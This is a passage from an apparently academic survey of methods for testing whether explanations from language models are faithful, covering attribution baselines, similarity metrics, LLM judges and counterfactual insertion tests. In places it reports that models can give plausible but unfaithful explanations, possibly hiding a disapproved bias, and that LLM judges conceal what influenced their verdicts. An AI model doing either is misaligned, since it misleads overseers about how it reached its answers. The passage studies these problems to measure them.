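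The LLM's sentences would also repeat any errors in the attribution. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) notes that a slight change in the input can significantly alter a post-hoc explanation even if the prediction stays the same. Two nearly identical borrowers could then receive different reasons for the same decision, even if the LLM reported both attributions accurately.

### Attributions compared with random words

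Kroeger and colleagues also explained classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Here, the prediction gap on important words is the change in the classifier's output after a program removes the words that the explanation marks as important. On film reviews, the gap was 0.486 for LIME, 0.332 for GPT-4 with the plain perturbation prompt, and 0.291 for randomly chosen words. The difference between GPT-4 and random words is about as large as the standard error of either figure, so it could easily be chance. All six methods that use the network's internal layers did worse than random words, with gaps between 0.140 and 0.229.

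Without the random baseline, a gap of 0.229 might have looked like evidence of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison the core of their evaluation. ICE takes the 20% of words that an attribution ranks highest, keeps them, and removes or replaces the rest. It then measures how much of the original prediction survives:

score retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅)).

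Here s(x) is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, s(r) is the score with only the top words left intact, and s(∅) is the score for an empty text. ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats, so an uninformative attribution should have a win rate of about 50%.

For example, a model classifies the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and the attribution consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting everything else lowers the score to 0.72, and an empty text scores 0.50, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.79. If this is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

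The result changes if ICE fills the gaps with words from other texts. The model then receives "gorgeous a seductive an", its score falls to 0.61, and retention is only 0.39. The win rate drops to 68%, although the attribution and the model are the same. Both methods produce text unlike the model's normal input, because deleting words makes the text unnaturally short, while replacing them preserves the length but can introduce misleading words.

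Basu and Chakraborty applied ICE to attention and gradient attributions for seven LLMs with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The largest disagreement was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the attention attributions had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the two figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. In 23 of the 28 comparisons for attention, the win rates from both methods were on the same side of 55%, the threshold for positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate.

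With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as worse than random. Sixteen of the 18 were between 40% and 50%, so many were hardly distinguishable from chance. But some individual explanations clearly failed. For the phrase about the gorgeous movie, the gradient method selected "a" and had a win rate of 0%.

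The problem also affects scores that don't use a random baseline. Basu and Chakraborty ran a comparison that included the reasoning steps of larger models. In one case, removing the supposedly important steps gave an apparently excellent raw score of 0.95, but the win rate was 19% because removing random steps usually did more damage.

ICE tests attributions, so a high win rate can show that "gorgeous" and "seductive" contribute much to the prediction, but not that a sentence about these words describes their role correctly. The extension to reasoning steps also measures only what happens when a step is missing. Free-text self-explanations need tests that check their content against the model's behaviour.

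Basu and Chakraborty also examined whether attributions that resemble human ones are more faithful. They used the words that workers had highlighted for e-SNLI, and measured the overlap with an attribution as

overlap = words in both sets ÷ words in either set.

They then correlated this overlap with the win rate for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. The correlations were all between −0.02 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant. With 351 to 493 examples per comparison, the experiment could have missed a correlation below about 0.14. Noise may also have hidden a stronger relationship, since each example's win rate depends on 50 random sets and people don't always highlight the same words for the same label. Still, these results give no evidence that a developer could check agreement with human highlights instead of testing the model.

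## Scoring by similarity to human explanations and by LLM judges

Researchers often score full-sentence explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. A program compares the generated explanation with a reference, which is an explanation that a person wrote for the same input. Three metrics are especially common:

- **BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of the generated explanation also appears in the reference. For each n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of its n-word sequences that the reference contains. The score is b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where b is 1 unless the generated explanation is shorter than the reference, which lowers it.
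- **ROUGE** is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. If this series makes up a share P of the generated text and R of the reference, the score is 2PR / (P + R).
- **BERTScore** uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "vehicle" gets credit for being close to "truck".

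### Two examples

One of the human explanations in e-SNLI is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". Suppose a model generates the same sentence with "not" before "touching". The reference contains 12 of its 13 words, 10 of its 12 two-word sequences, 8 of its 11 three-word sequences and 7 of its 10 four-word sequences. BLEU is therefore

(12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 7/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.79,

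and ROUGE-L is 0.96, although the sentence now means the opposite.

Another model might generate "Leaning over the vehicle puts his body in contact with it." This is a good explanation, but it shares only "over" and "it" with the reference. ROUGE-L is 0.17 and BLEU is 0, because no two consecutive words match. (Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where one such sentence only lowers the total.)

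BERTScore would penalize the second sentence less, but it would probably still score the first higher, because almost every word in it has an exact counterpart. It also helps little when two correct explanations give different reasons. In an example from *e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021), the answer to "Is the girl happy?" is "yes", either because she has a big smile or because her team just scored a goal.

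One alternative is to use a natural language inference model, which can detect when one sentence contradicts another. *Tell Me Why* (2024), on fact-checking in public health, uses such metrics partly because they don't need a reference.

### Correlations with human ratings

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, compared automatic metrics with people's ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect each other's probabilities. BERTScore and BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of text, correlated more strongly with people's ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. But none of the 11 metrics did well, according to Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. The best metric had an average correlation of 0.39 with the ratings,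 while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

Kayser and colleagues carried out a larger comparison, with 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. Their e-ViL rating works as follows:

1. Crowdworkers first answer the question themselves. The researchers discard the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong.
2. The workers then judge whether the explanation justifies the answer, given the image and the question. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0.
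3. The explanation's score is the average over three workers.

Workers rated only explanations of correct answers. Kayser and colleagues calculate a model's overall score by multiplying its average explanation score by its task score, so that a model can't do well by explaining only a few easy answers.

The table shows rank correlations between some of the metrics and this rating. VQA-X contains questions about photographs, e-SNLI-VE replaces the premises of e-SNLI with photographs, and VCR contains questions about film scenes that require common sense to answer.

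| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

BERTScore's 0.293 was the highest overall. The low figures for VCR fit the problem in the happy girl example, since Kayser and colleagues suspect that speculative questions allow more varied explanations.

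These correlations are for single explanations with three raters each, so some of the disagreement must be rater noise. A metric that scores single explanations poorly could also still rank whole systems correctly, because errors average out. However, Schuff and colleagues report that in one of their earlier studies, even large differences between systems' automatic scores did not show up in human ratings.

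Where automatic metrics do correlate with human ratings, the correlation may partly reflect fluency. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore scores matched human ratings of grammar well, but clearly diverged from human ratings of whether explanations were sufficient and concise. Researchers kept using these metrics partly because of cost. Even Kayser and colleagues chose their models' training settings with automatic metrics, because having people rate every version would have been too expensive.

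### Testing the reference

Similarity to a human explanation is a poor measure of quality if the human explanation is bad. Kayser and colleagues had workers rate the human explanations as well, and 17% of the ratings for e-SNLI-VE were "no" or "weak no".

Yao and colleagues evaluated human explanations by whether they help a model do the task. Their metric, TREU, extends the simulatability score by adding a second model that has already seen explanations in training:

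TREU = (A_both − A_none) + (A_test − A_none).

A_none is the model's accuracy without explanations, A_test is its accuracy when it gets them only at test time, and A_both is its accuracy when it gets them in both training and testing. The second bracket is the simulatability score.

The table shows the results for T5-base. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the model's errors that disappeared when it had explanations during both training and testing.

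| Dataset | A_none | A_test | A_both | TREU | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 | 97% |
| Cos-E, five answers | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 50% |
| Cos-E, three answers | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 | 80% |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 | 58% |

Earlier researchers had called the Cos-E explanations noisy, but a model trained with them clearly benefited. The explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE hurt the performance of models that had not seen any in training. Yao and colleagues suspect the frequent negation in these explanations is the cause, but they did not test this.

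They consider TREU more reliable than the simulatability score because it ranked the datasets in the same order for T5 and BART, while the simulatability score reversed the order of e-SNLI and ComVE between the two models. This evidence is weak because BART's simulatability scores for those two datasets differ by only 0.014, and its TREU scores by only 0.024.

A bigger problem is that TREU favours datasets on which the model does badly without explanations. On ComVE, T5 could gain at most 12 points from explanations, compared with almost 43 on ECQA. Ranking the datasets by the share of errors removed instead moves e-SNLI from fourth place to second, for both T5 and BART. ECQA still comes first, but its explanations are long and discuss every possible answer, so they may just reveal the right one. Yao and colleagues also warn that people may not judge higher-scoring explanations to be better.

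### What a single score leaves out

Schuff and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation depends on who it is for. A perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English, and a developer may want details that would confuse a customer. Comparing an explanation with one reference can't account for these differences.

A single score also combines different qualities. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions and support their answers by selecting sentences from Wikipedia, not by writing new text. One system correctly stated the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. It selected one of the two sentences a reader needs to verify the answer and an irrelevant sentence about the town's size, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. Selecting both necessary sentences and four irrelevant ones would also score 0.5, but only that selection would let a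 reader verify the answer.

Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The score used for the systems' official ranking also correlated less with the ratings for more recent systems. Schuff and colleagues attribute this decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. This is plausible, but with only ten real systems spread over several periods, the decline could be due to chance.

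### ChatGPT as a judge

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference explanation, and it can recognise a good explanation even when its wording is unexpected. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, as a judge of 300 human-written explanations. They took 100 each from e-SNLI, LIAR-PLUS (fact-checks) and Latent Hatred (implicit hate speech).

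ChatGPT and human raters scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers first tried crowdworkers, who hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's α was 0.139, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Trained graduate students reached an α of 0.721. Their ratings took 30 hours and cost $450, while ChatGPT's took two hours and cost $2.

The correlations between ChatGPT's scores and the students' ranged from 0.636 to 0.888, much higher than those for BLEU or BERTScore in the earlier studies. To test how fine ChatGPT's distinctions were, Huang and colleagues grouped the scores into two, three or seven levels. The table shows the F1 scores, with brackets giving the F1 score from always choosing the most common level.

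| Dataset and quality | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, informativeness | 0.88 (0.60) | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.36 (0.10) |
| e-SNLI, clarity | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.77 (0.43) | 0.51 (0.16) |
| Fact-checks, informativeness | 0.97 (0.88) | 0.84 (0.77) | 0.53 (0.32) |
| Fact-checks, clarity | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.90 (0.84) | 0.58 (0.50) |
| Hate speech, informativeness | 0.97 (0.96) | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.58 (0.28) |
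| Hate speech, clarity | 0.95 (0.96) | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.23) |

Labelling every fact-check explanation "high" would have scored 0.91, so ChatGPT's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. For the clarity of the hate-speech explanations, ChatGPT did slightly worse than that simple rule. On a seven-level scale, it often missed the exact score but was typically off by less than one point.

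Asking ChatGPT to choose the better of two explanations, instead of scoring each one directly, did not fix its trouble with fine distinctions. For informativeness on e-SNLI and the hate-speech data, its F1 score stayed below 0.40 even when the students' scores for the two explanations were three points apart. When Huang and colleagues added the most similar rated example to the prompt, comparisons improved on average, but direct scoring mostly got worse.

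Since people wrote all 300 explanations, the study doesn't show how ChatGPT would rate a model's fluent but false ones.

### Three judges and 48 participants

A more recent study, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), did use explanations written by models. It examined quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in full precision and in three quantized forms, explained their answers on e-SNLI. Human participants and three LLM judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B) rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence.

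The LLM judges gave much higher scores than the human participants. Participants rated the trustworthiness of explanations from one quantized version of the smallest Qwen model at 2.98 on average, while DeepSeek-R1 gave every explanation a 5. The trustworthiness scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were closely correlated (0.862), but Gemma3-27B's scores had almost no correlation with either (0.012 and −0.088). All three judges agreed fairly well on coherence.

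No judge's ratings correlated significantly with the participants'. The highest correlation was 0.507, for DeepSeek-R1 on trustworthiness (p = 0.093), followed by 0.498 for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence. The p-values show that Wang and colleagues correlated only 12 averages, one per version. A correlation of 0.5 isn't significant with so few data points, so the result doesn't show that the judges' ratings are unrelated to people's.

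In the published averages, both correlations depend on one quantized form of the 32-billion-parameter model, which the participants and both judges rated lowest. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's correlation falls from 0.507 to about −0.25, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.498 to about 0.17. The judges seem to have identified the one clearly worse version, but they couldn't rank the others as people did. ChatGPT had similar difficulty with fine distinctions.

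The human averages are also uncertain. The 48 participants each rated 15 explanations, and half of the material consisted of edited inputs instead of sentences, so each average is based on about 30 ratings. Two unusually strict participants could have changed a version's rank. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length because the real differences were small.

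### Judges' biases

Other research supports this suspicion, although it mostly concerns judges of LLM responses in general. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) surveys earlier work and lists preferences for answers that are longer, in a certain position, from the judge's own model family, or eloquent but less accurate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

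Some of these biases could distort the scores that explanations receive. In Wang and Atanasova's revision loop, explanations got longer every round, so a judge biased toward length might score them higher even if the content were no better. In the REFLEX study, ChatGPT rated explanations it had written as the least misleading, which may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

Asking a judge for its reasons does not reliably reveal such biases. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave LLM judges prompts containing false information about who had written a response (such as an expert or an LLM) and when. This influenced their verdicts, but they rarely mentioned it and usually cited the quality of the content instead. A judge's reasons are also self-explanations, and they can be unfaithful in the same way as the explanations it rates.

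### Why agreement with people doesn't validate a test of faithfulness

An LLM judge that had none of these biases and always matched the ratings of careful people would measure plausibility very well, but it still couldn't measure faithfulness.

Schuff and colleagues show why with a thought experiment in which one system replaces another while the explanation stays the same. In the atheism example, this could mean that the first classifier labels a message "atheism" because of its arguments against God, while the second does so because of the word "Posting" in the header. Both come with the explanation that the writer argues against God, which is faithful only to the first classifier. A person who sees only the message, the label and the explanation can't tell the two cases apart and must give the same rating in both. A judge that perfectly matched human ratings would give that rating too,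 so it would be wrong about one of the classifiers. BLEU and BERTScore have the same limitation, because the human reference doesn't change either.

Rewording the questionnaire can't fix this. Wang and colleagues asked whether people could rely on the explanation, and Schuff and colleagues asked whether it helped them understand how the model came up with its answer. Participants could only report their impressions, even though both questions sound as if they were about faithfulness.

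Wang and colleagues also tested faithfulness by checking whether explanations mention a misleading hint that changed the answer. Across the 12 versions of Qwen, participants' trustworthiness ratings and pass rates on e-SNLI had a correlation of only about 0.15, calculated from the published figures. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 12 versions and different samples of explanations, but it gives no reason to use one measure in place of the other.

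## Testing explanations by changing the input

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function F(x, y, ε, M) of the input, the answer, the explanation and the model. BLEU and LLM judges that read only the text leave out M. Including M requires information about how the model behaves, which testers usually get by changing the input and running the model again. Kroeger and colleagues' prediction gaps test feature rankings this way. When the explanation is a sentence, it is less obvious what to change, because a sentence doesn't rank the features and often contains words that aren't in the input.

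### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced the inserted-word test, which they call the counterfactual test, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). An explanation fails if it doesn't mention an inserted word or phrase that changed the answer. Later researchers used the test to score G-TEx and the revision loop.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, white shirt and black bowtie playing an instrument in a symphony. The hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. The program then changes the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit." The model predicts contradiction, with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The word "blue" changed the prediction but isn't in the explanation, so the explanation fails the test. A good explanation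 would have been that the suit is black.

Atanasova and colleagues searched for insertions that change the answer by trying random adjectives and adverbs, and by training a second network, the editor, to propose text that would lead to a different label. For one T5 model on e-SNLI, random words changed the answer for 38.85% of inputs. For 23.46% of all inputs, the answer changed but the new explanation left out the inserted word. The editor's insertions changed the answer for 56.70% of inputs and caused this failure for 26.15%. With both sets of insertions combined, the share of inputs with a failure rose to 34.63%.

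The rate therefore depends on how hard the tester searches, as does the success rate of an attack that looks for contradictions. Word matching can miss paraphrases of the inserted text, but one of the researchers read 800 cases and found none.

A harder problem is that an insertion can change how the model processes the rest of the input. For the premise "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar", a model correctly predicted contradiction. When the editor inserted "together" before "at a bar", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "Two women are three women." The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "together". But if the extra word made the model overlook the difference in number, the explanation would be false but arguably faithful, because treating two women as three led to the answer. Atanasova and colleagues expect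 such cases to be rare, but they did not check.

### Rebuilding the input from the reasons

In their other test, the model receives only the reasons stated in the explanation. If those reasons were enough for the answer, the model should give the same answer.

On e-SNLI, most explanations follow a few sentence patterns, so a program can split each one into a new premise and hypothesis. In one case, the premise is about people talking in front of a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model predicted neutral, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. The model then predicted entailment, with the explanation that one is a rephrasing of the other. It seems fair to count the original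 explanation as a failure, since the original answer more likely depended on the mention of the work building.

In ComVE, the model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense, and the program replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model picked the second sentence and explained that monkeys have short necks. Given "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked the first. Perhaps it had rejected long-necked monkeys only in comparison with giraffes, which the explanation didn't mention.

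The program could rebuild all the ComVE inputs but only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI inputs. In the paper's table, the explanation failed for 22.7% to 40.3% of all ComVE inputs and 7.7% to 9.7% of all e-SNLI inputs, depending on the model, but the text gives a maximum of 14% for e-SNLI. The test needs different rules for each dataset, and Atanasova and colleagues found none that worked for the questions in Cos-E.

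None of the four ways of training a model to explain itself was consistently better on either test. Models that wrote the explanation without knowing the answer did slightly worse in most cases, although one might expect an explanation to be more honest if it isn't written to defend an answer.

### The explanation that repeats everything

An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes the counterfactual test, because it contains the inserted word, but it doesn't show the reader which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a test must check whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

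They also object to counting a word as influential only when inserting it changes the answer. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the answer and be counted. A word that raises it from 1% to 49% may leave the answer the same and be ignored, although its effect is much larger.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) fixes both problems. It measures the effect of insertion i as

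I_i = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P and Q are the model's probabilities for each label y before and after the insertion. M_i is 1 if the new explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two:

CCT = Σ (I_i − Ī)(M_i − M̄) / √( Σ (I_i − Ī)² × Σ (M_i − M̄)² ).

Ī and M̄ are averages over all insertions. In one example, the premise is about four horses pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 gave neutral a probability of 75.0% and contradiction 23.6%. When the program inserted "joyous" to describe the horses, the probabilities changed to 4.9% and 94.4%, so I = ½ (0.701 + 0.708) ≈ 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", so M = 1.

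In an invented example, four insertions have effects of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and only the first two change the answer. The table compares three models.

| Which words the explanations mention | Passes the counterfactual test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| The two with the largest effects | 100% | 0.95 |
| Those with effects of 0.8 and 0.2 | 50% | 0.32 |
| All four | 100% | Undefined |

The last score is undefined because M never varies. If a model mentions words without regard to their effects, its expected CCT is about 0, however many words it mentions.

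The change matters in practice. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining:

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the counterfactual test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on one test and the worst on the other. Its explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not these had any effect. The repetition may come from the prompt, which contained 20 solved examples with human explanations. Siegel and colleagues warn that such examples can affect the score as much as the model does.

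Like the counterfactual test, the CCT doesn't check whether an explanation uses the word sensibly.

### Long explanations and large models

A follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), found a flaw in the correlation. Random insertions rarely change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. When influential words are this rare, the correlation falls much more if an explanation mentions unimportant words than if it leaves out influential ones.

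To show this, they simplified the CCT by recording only whether the answer changed, not by how much. The simpler score explained 92% of the variation in the original and can be written as

φ = √k (d − f) / √( (dk + f)((1 − d)k + 1 − f) ).

Here d is the detection rate (the share of influential words that the explanations mention), f is the false-alarm rate (the share of unimportant words that they mention), and k is the ratio of influential words to unimportant ones. The table applies the formula to two invented models.

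| Explanations | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | φ if half of the insertions change the answer | φ if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Short | 40% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The ranking flips, although neither model's explanations have changed. Which one looks more faithful depends on how often the tester's insertions happen to work.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose F-AUROC, which does not depend on that frequency. They prompt a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and use the area under the curve as the score. A score of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect. The score doesn't require label probabilities, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

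They tested 75 models from 13 families. Most were open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they also included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. All the scores also correlated positively with accuracy on the task, F-AUROC most strongly.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend on a different test. The model explains its answer by rewriting the input in a way that should change the answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the answer does change. The correlation between model size and faithfulness was 0.87, and the share of faithful explanations rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. This trend can't continue for many doublings because the score can't exceed 100%.

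The trend may not mean that larger models have more information about their own decisions. A more capable model probably changes its answer mostly in response to words that would also matter to a person, and a plausible explanation would mention those words anyway. Siegel and colleagues similarly argue that on common-sense tasks like theirs, an accurate model has little incentive to give a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They warn that the results could overestimate faithfulness where a model has an incentive to hide something, such as a bias that people would disapprove of.

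Large models also still fail in unpredictable ways. In one case, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%, because he might be sweeping indoors. When the program changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

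### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Inserted words test only the words that somebody thought to insert. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, instead compare how much every word of the original input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Their metric, CC-SHAP, has four steps:

1. Use SHAP to calculate each input word's contribution φ_j to the answer. This requires hiding different sets of words and running the model on the rest.
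2. Divide each contribution by the total size of all contributions: r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|. Words that count against the answer keep their minus sign.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results for each input word.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.93. If they contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is 0.02, because the explanation draws mainly on a word that hardly affected the answer.

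Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar contributions necessary for a faithful explanation, but similar contributions aren't sufficient. The sentence "The colour of the suit played no part" would probably draw heavily on the word "blue". If "blue" had in fact decided the answer, the explanation would be unfaithful but could still score well.

They ran CC-SHAP and seven existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the highest average CC-SHAP for explanations written after the answer was 0.18, for a version of Mistral trained for chat. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without that training. Unlike the later studies, they found no clear trend with model size, but they could easily have missed one with so few examples and only a few model sizes between 7 and 40 billion parameters.

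The table shows the share of e-SNLI explanations that passed each of four other tests. The counterfactual test applies to explanations written after the answer, and the other three to reasoning written before it.

| Test | What the model must do to pass | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Mention an inserted word that changes the answer | 65% | 58% |
| Suggested answer | Resist the suggestion or admit its influence | 1% | 100% |
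| Mistake added to the reasoning | Change the answer | 58% | 0% |
| Reasoning paraphrased | Keep the answer | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer. It therefore scored 100% when the right response was to keep the answer and 0% when the right response was to change it. These scores provide little evidence about its explanations.

Some of the spread for Llama 2 is unsurprising because the tests measure different things. Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish explanatory faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Inserting a word into the input tests explanatory faithfulness, while adding a mistake to the reasoning tests causal faithfulness.

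CC-SHAP agreed most often with the counterfactual test, but the agreement was weak. On e-SNLI, the correlations for the 11 models ranged from −0.06 to 0.12. With 100 examples, correlations this small are hard to distinguish from zero. CC-SHAP is also slow, at about four minutes per example.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank use these results to argue that none of the tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. Their main argument is that the tests only compare outputs with each other or, in the case of CC-SHAP, the inputs' contributions to those outputs, without examining the process that produced the answer. A model could use separate internal processes to produce answers and explanations that happen to be consistent. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it.

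They add that a pass is always provisional, because the next edit might expose an inconsistency. They compare the tests to questioning a suspect for hours in the hope of a contradiction. A test of the model's internal workings would be more like a lie detector, which picks up signs that the suspect can't easily suppress.

Siegel and colleagues reply that changing an input does reveal something about the process. If the answer changes when "blue" is inserted, the model's decision depends on that word in that context, and the tester can compare the explanation with this fact. They also doubt that internal tests are more reliable. One such method searched a model's activations for signs that it knew an answer was false, but later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of test.

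The reply seems right about claims such as "the colour of the suit made no difference", which a tester can refute without looking inside the model. It doesn't help with claims about intermediate steps. If a model's explanation is that it first worked out where the man was and then compared this with the hypothesis, changing a word can't show whether it took those steps in that order. So the two sides disagree less than you would expect from their terms. Siegel and colleagues don't claim that passing the test proves faithfulness, and Parcalabescu and Frank accept that a faithful model has to be consistent.

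The wide spread of results supports the objection less strongly. It shows that the tests can't all measure faithfulness completely, but they could still measure different parts of it.

One possible improvement is to test concepts instead of exact words. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much changing each concept in a question, such as a job applicant's gender, affects the answer. It compares this with how often the model's explanations, including those for the changed questions, imply that the concept mattered. A model scores well if it often cites concepts with large effects and rarely cites those with negligible ones. But the method measures only behaviour, so the objection still applies.

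### Two metrics that disagree about half of the explanations

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues compared two more recent faithfulness metrics on four LLMs and six datasets to find out which explanations are most useful as solved examples in a prompt. Explanations written by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini were usually the most helpful. On e-SNLI, human explanations did slightly better, with 72.6% accuracy compared with 71.1% for the models' own explanations and 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini's.

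They then tried choosing the models' own explanations by faithfulness. One of their metrics comes from LExT, a framework that Shailya and colleagues published in 2025. It averages three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Question answering:** the model writes questions based on its explanation. Can the explanation answer them?
- **Counterfactual stability:** the model rewrites the explanation to support another answer. Does its prediction change?
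- **Contextual faithfulness:** the model names the important keywords in the input, and a program removes them. Does the model recognise that the remaining information is insufficient?

Only the middle score depends on both what the explanation contains and how the model answers. The question-answering score would be high for any clear explanation. In the atheism example, the explanation is that the writer argues against God. This answers the question "What does the writer argue against?" whether or not the classifier used the argument. The last score tests the keywords, which may not be in the explanation.

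The other metric, adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues, is close to the middle score. The model receives an explanation edited slightly to support a different answer, and passes if it switches to that answer. This measures how far the model follows an explanation in its prompt. A model that follows any explanation it is given would pass even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its decision.

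The two metrics gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the metrics aren't interchangeable and that researchers should treat conflicting results as uncertainty in the measurement. But the figure partly depends on their cutoff for LExT, which classified the highest-scoring quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. If the other metric classified three quarters as faithful, the results would differ for at least half of the explanations, even if both metrics ranked them in the same order.

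The effects on accuracy are better evidence of a real difference. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, choosing the most faithful explanations by the LExT score lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points compared with a random choice, while choosing them by the other metric lowered it by 40.5 points. Averaged over all models and datasets, choosing by either metric raised accuracy by about one point.

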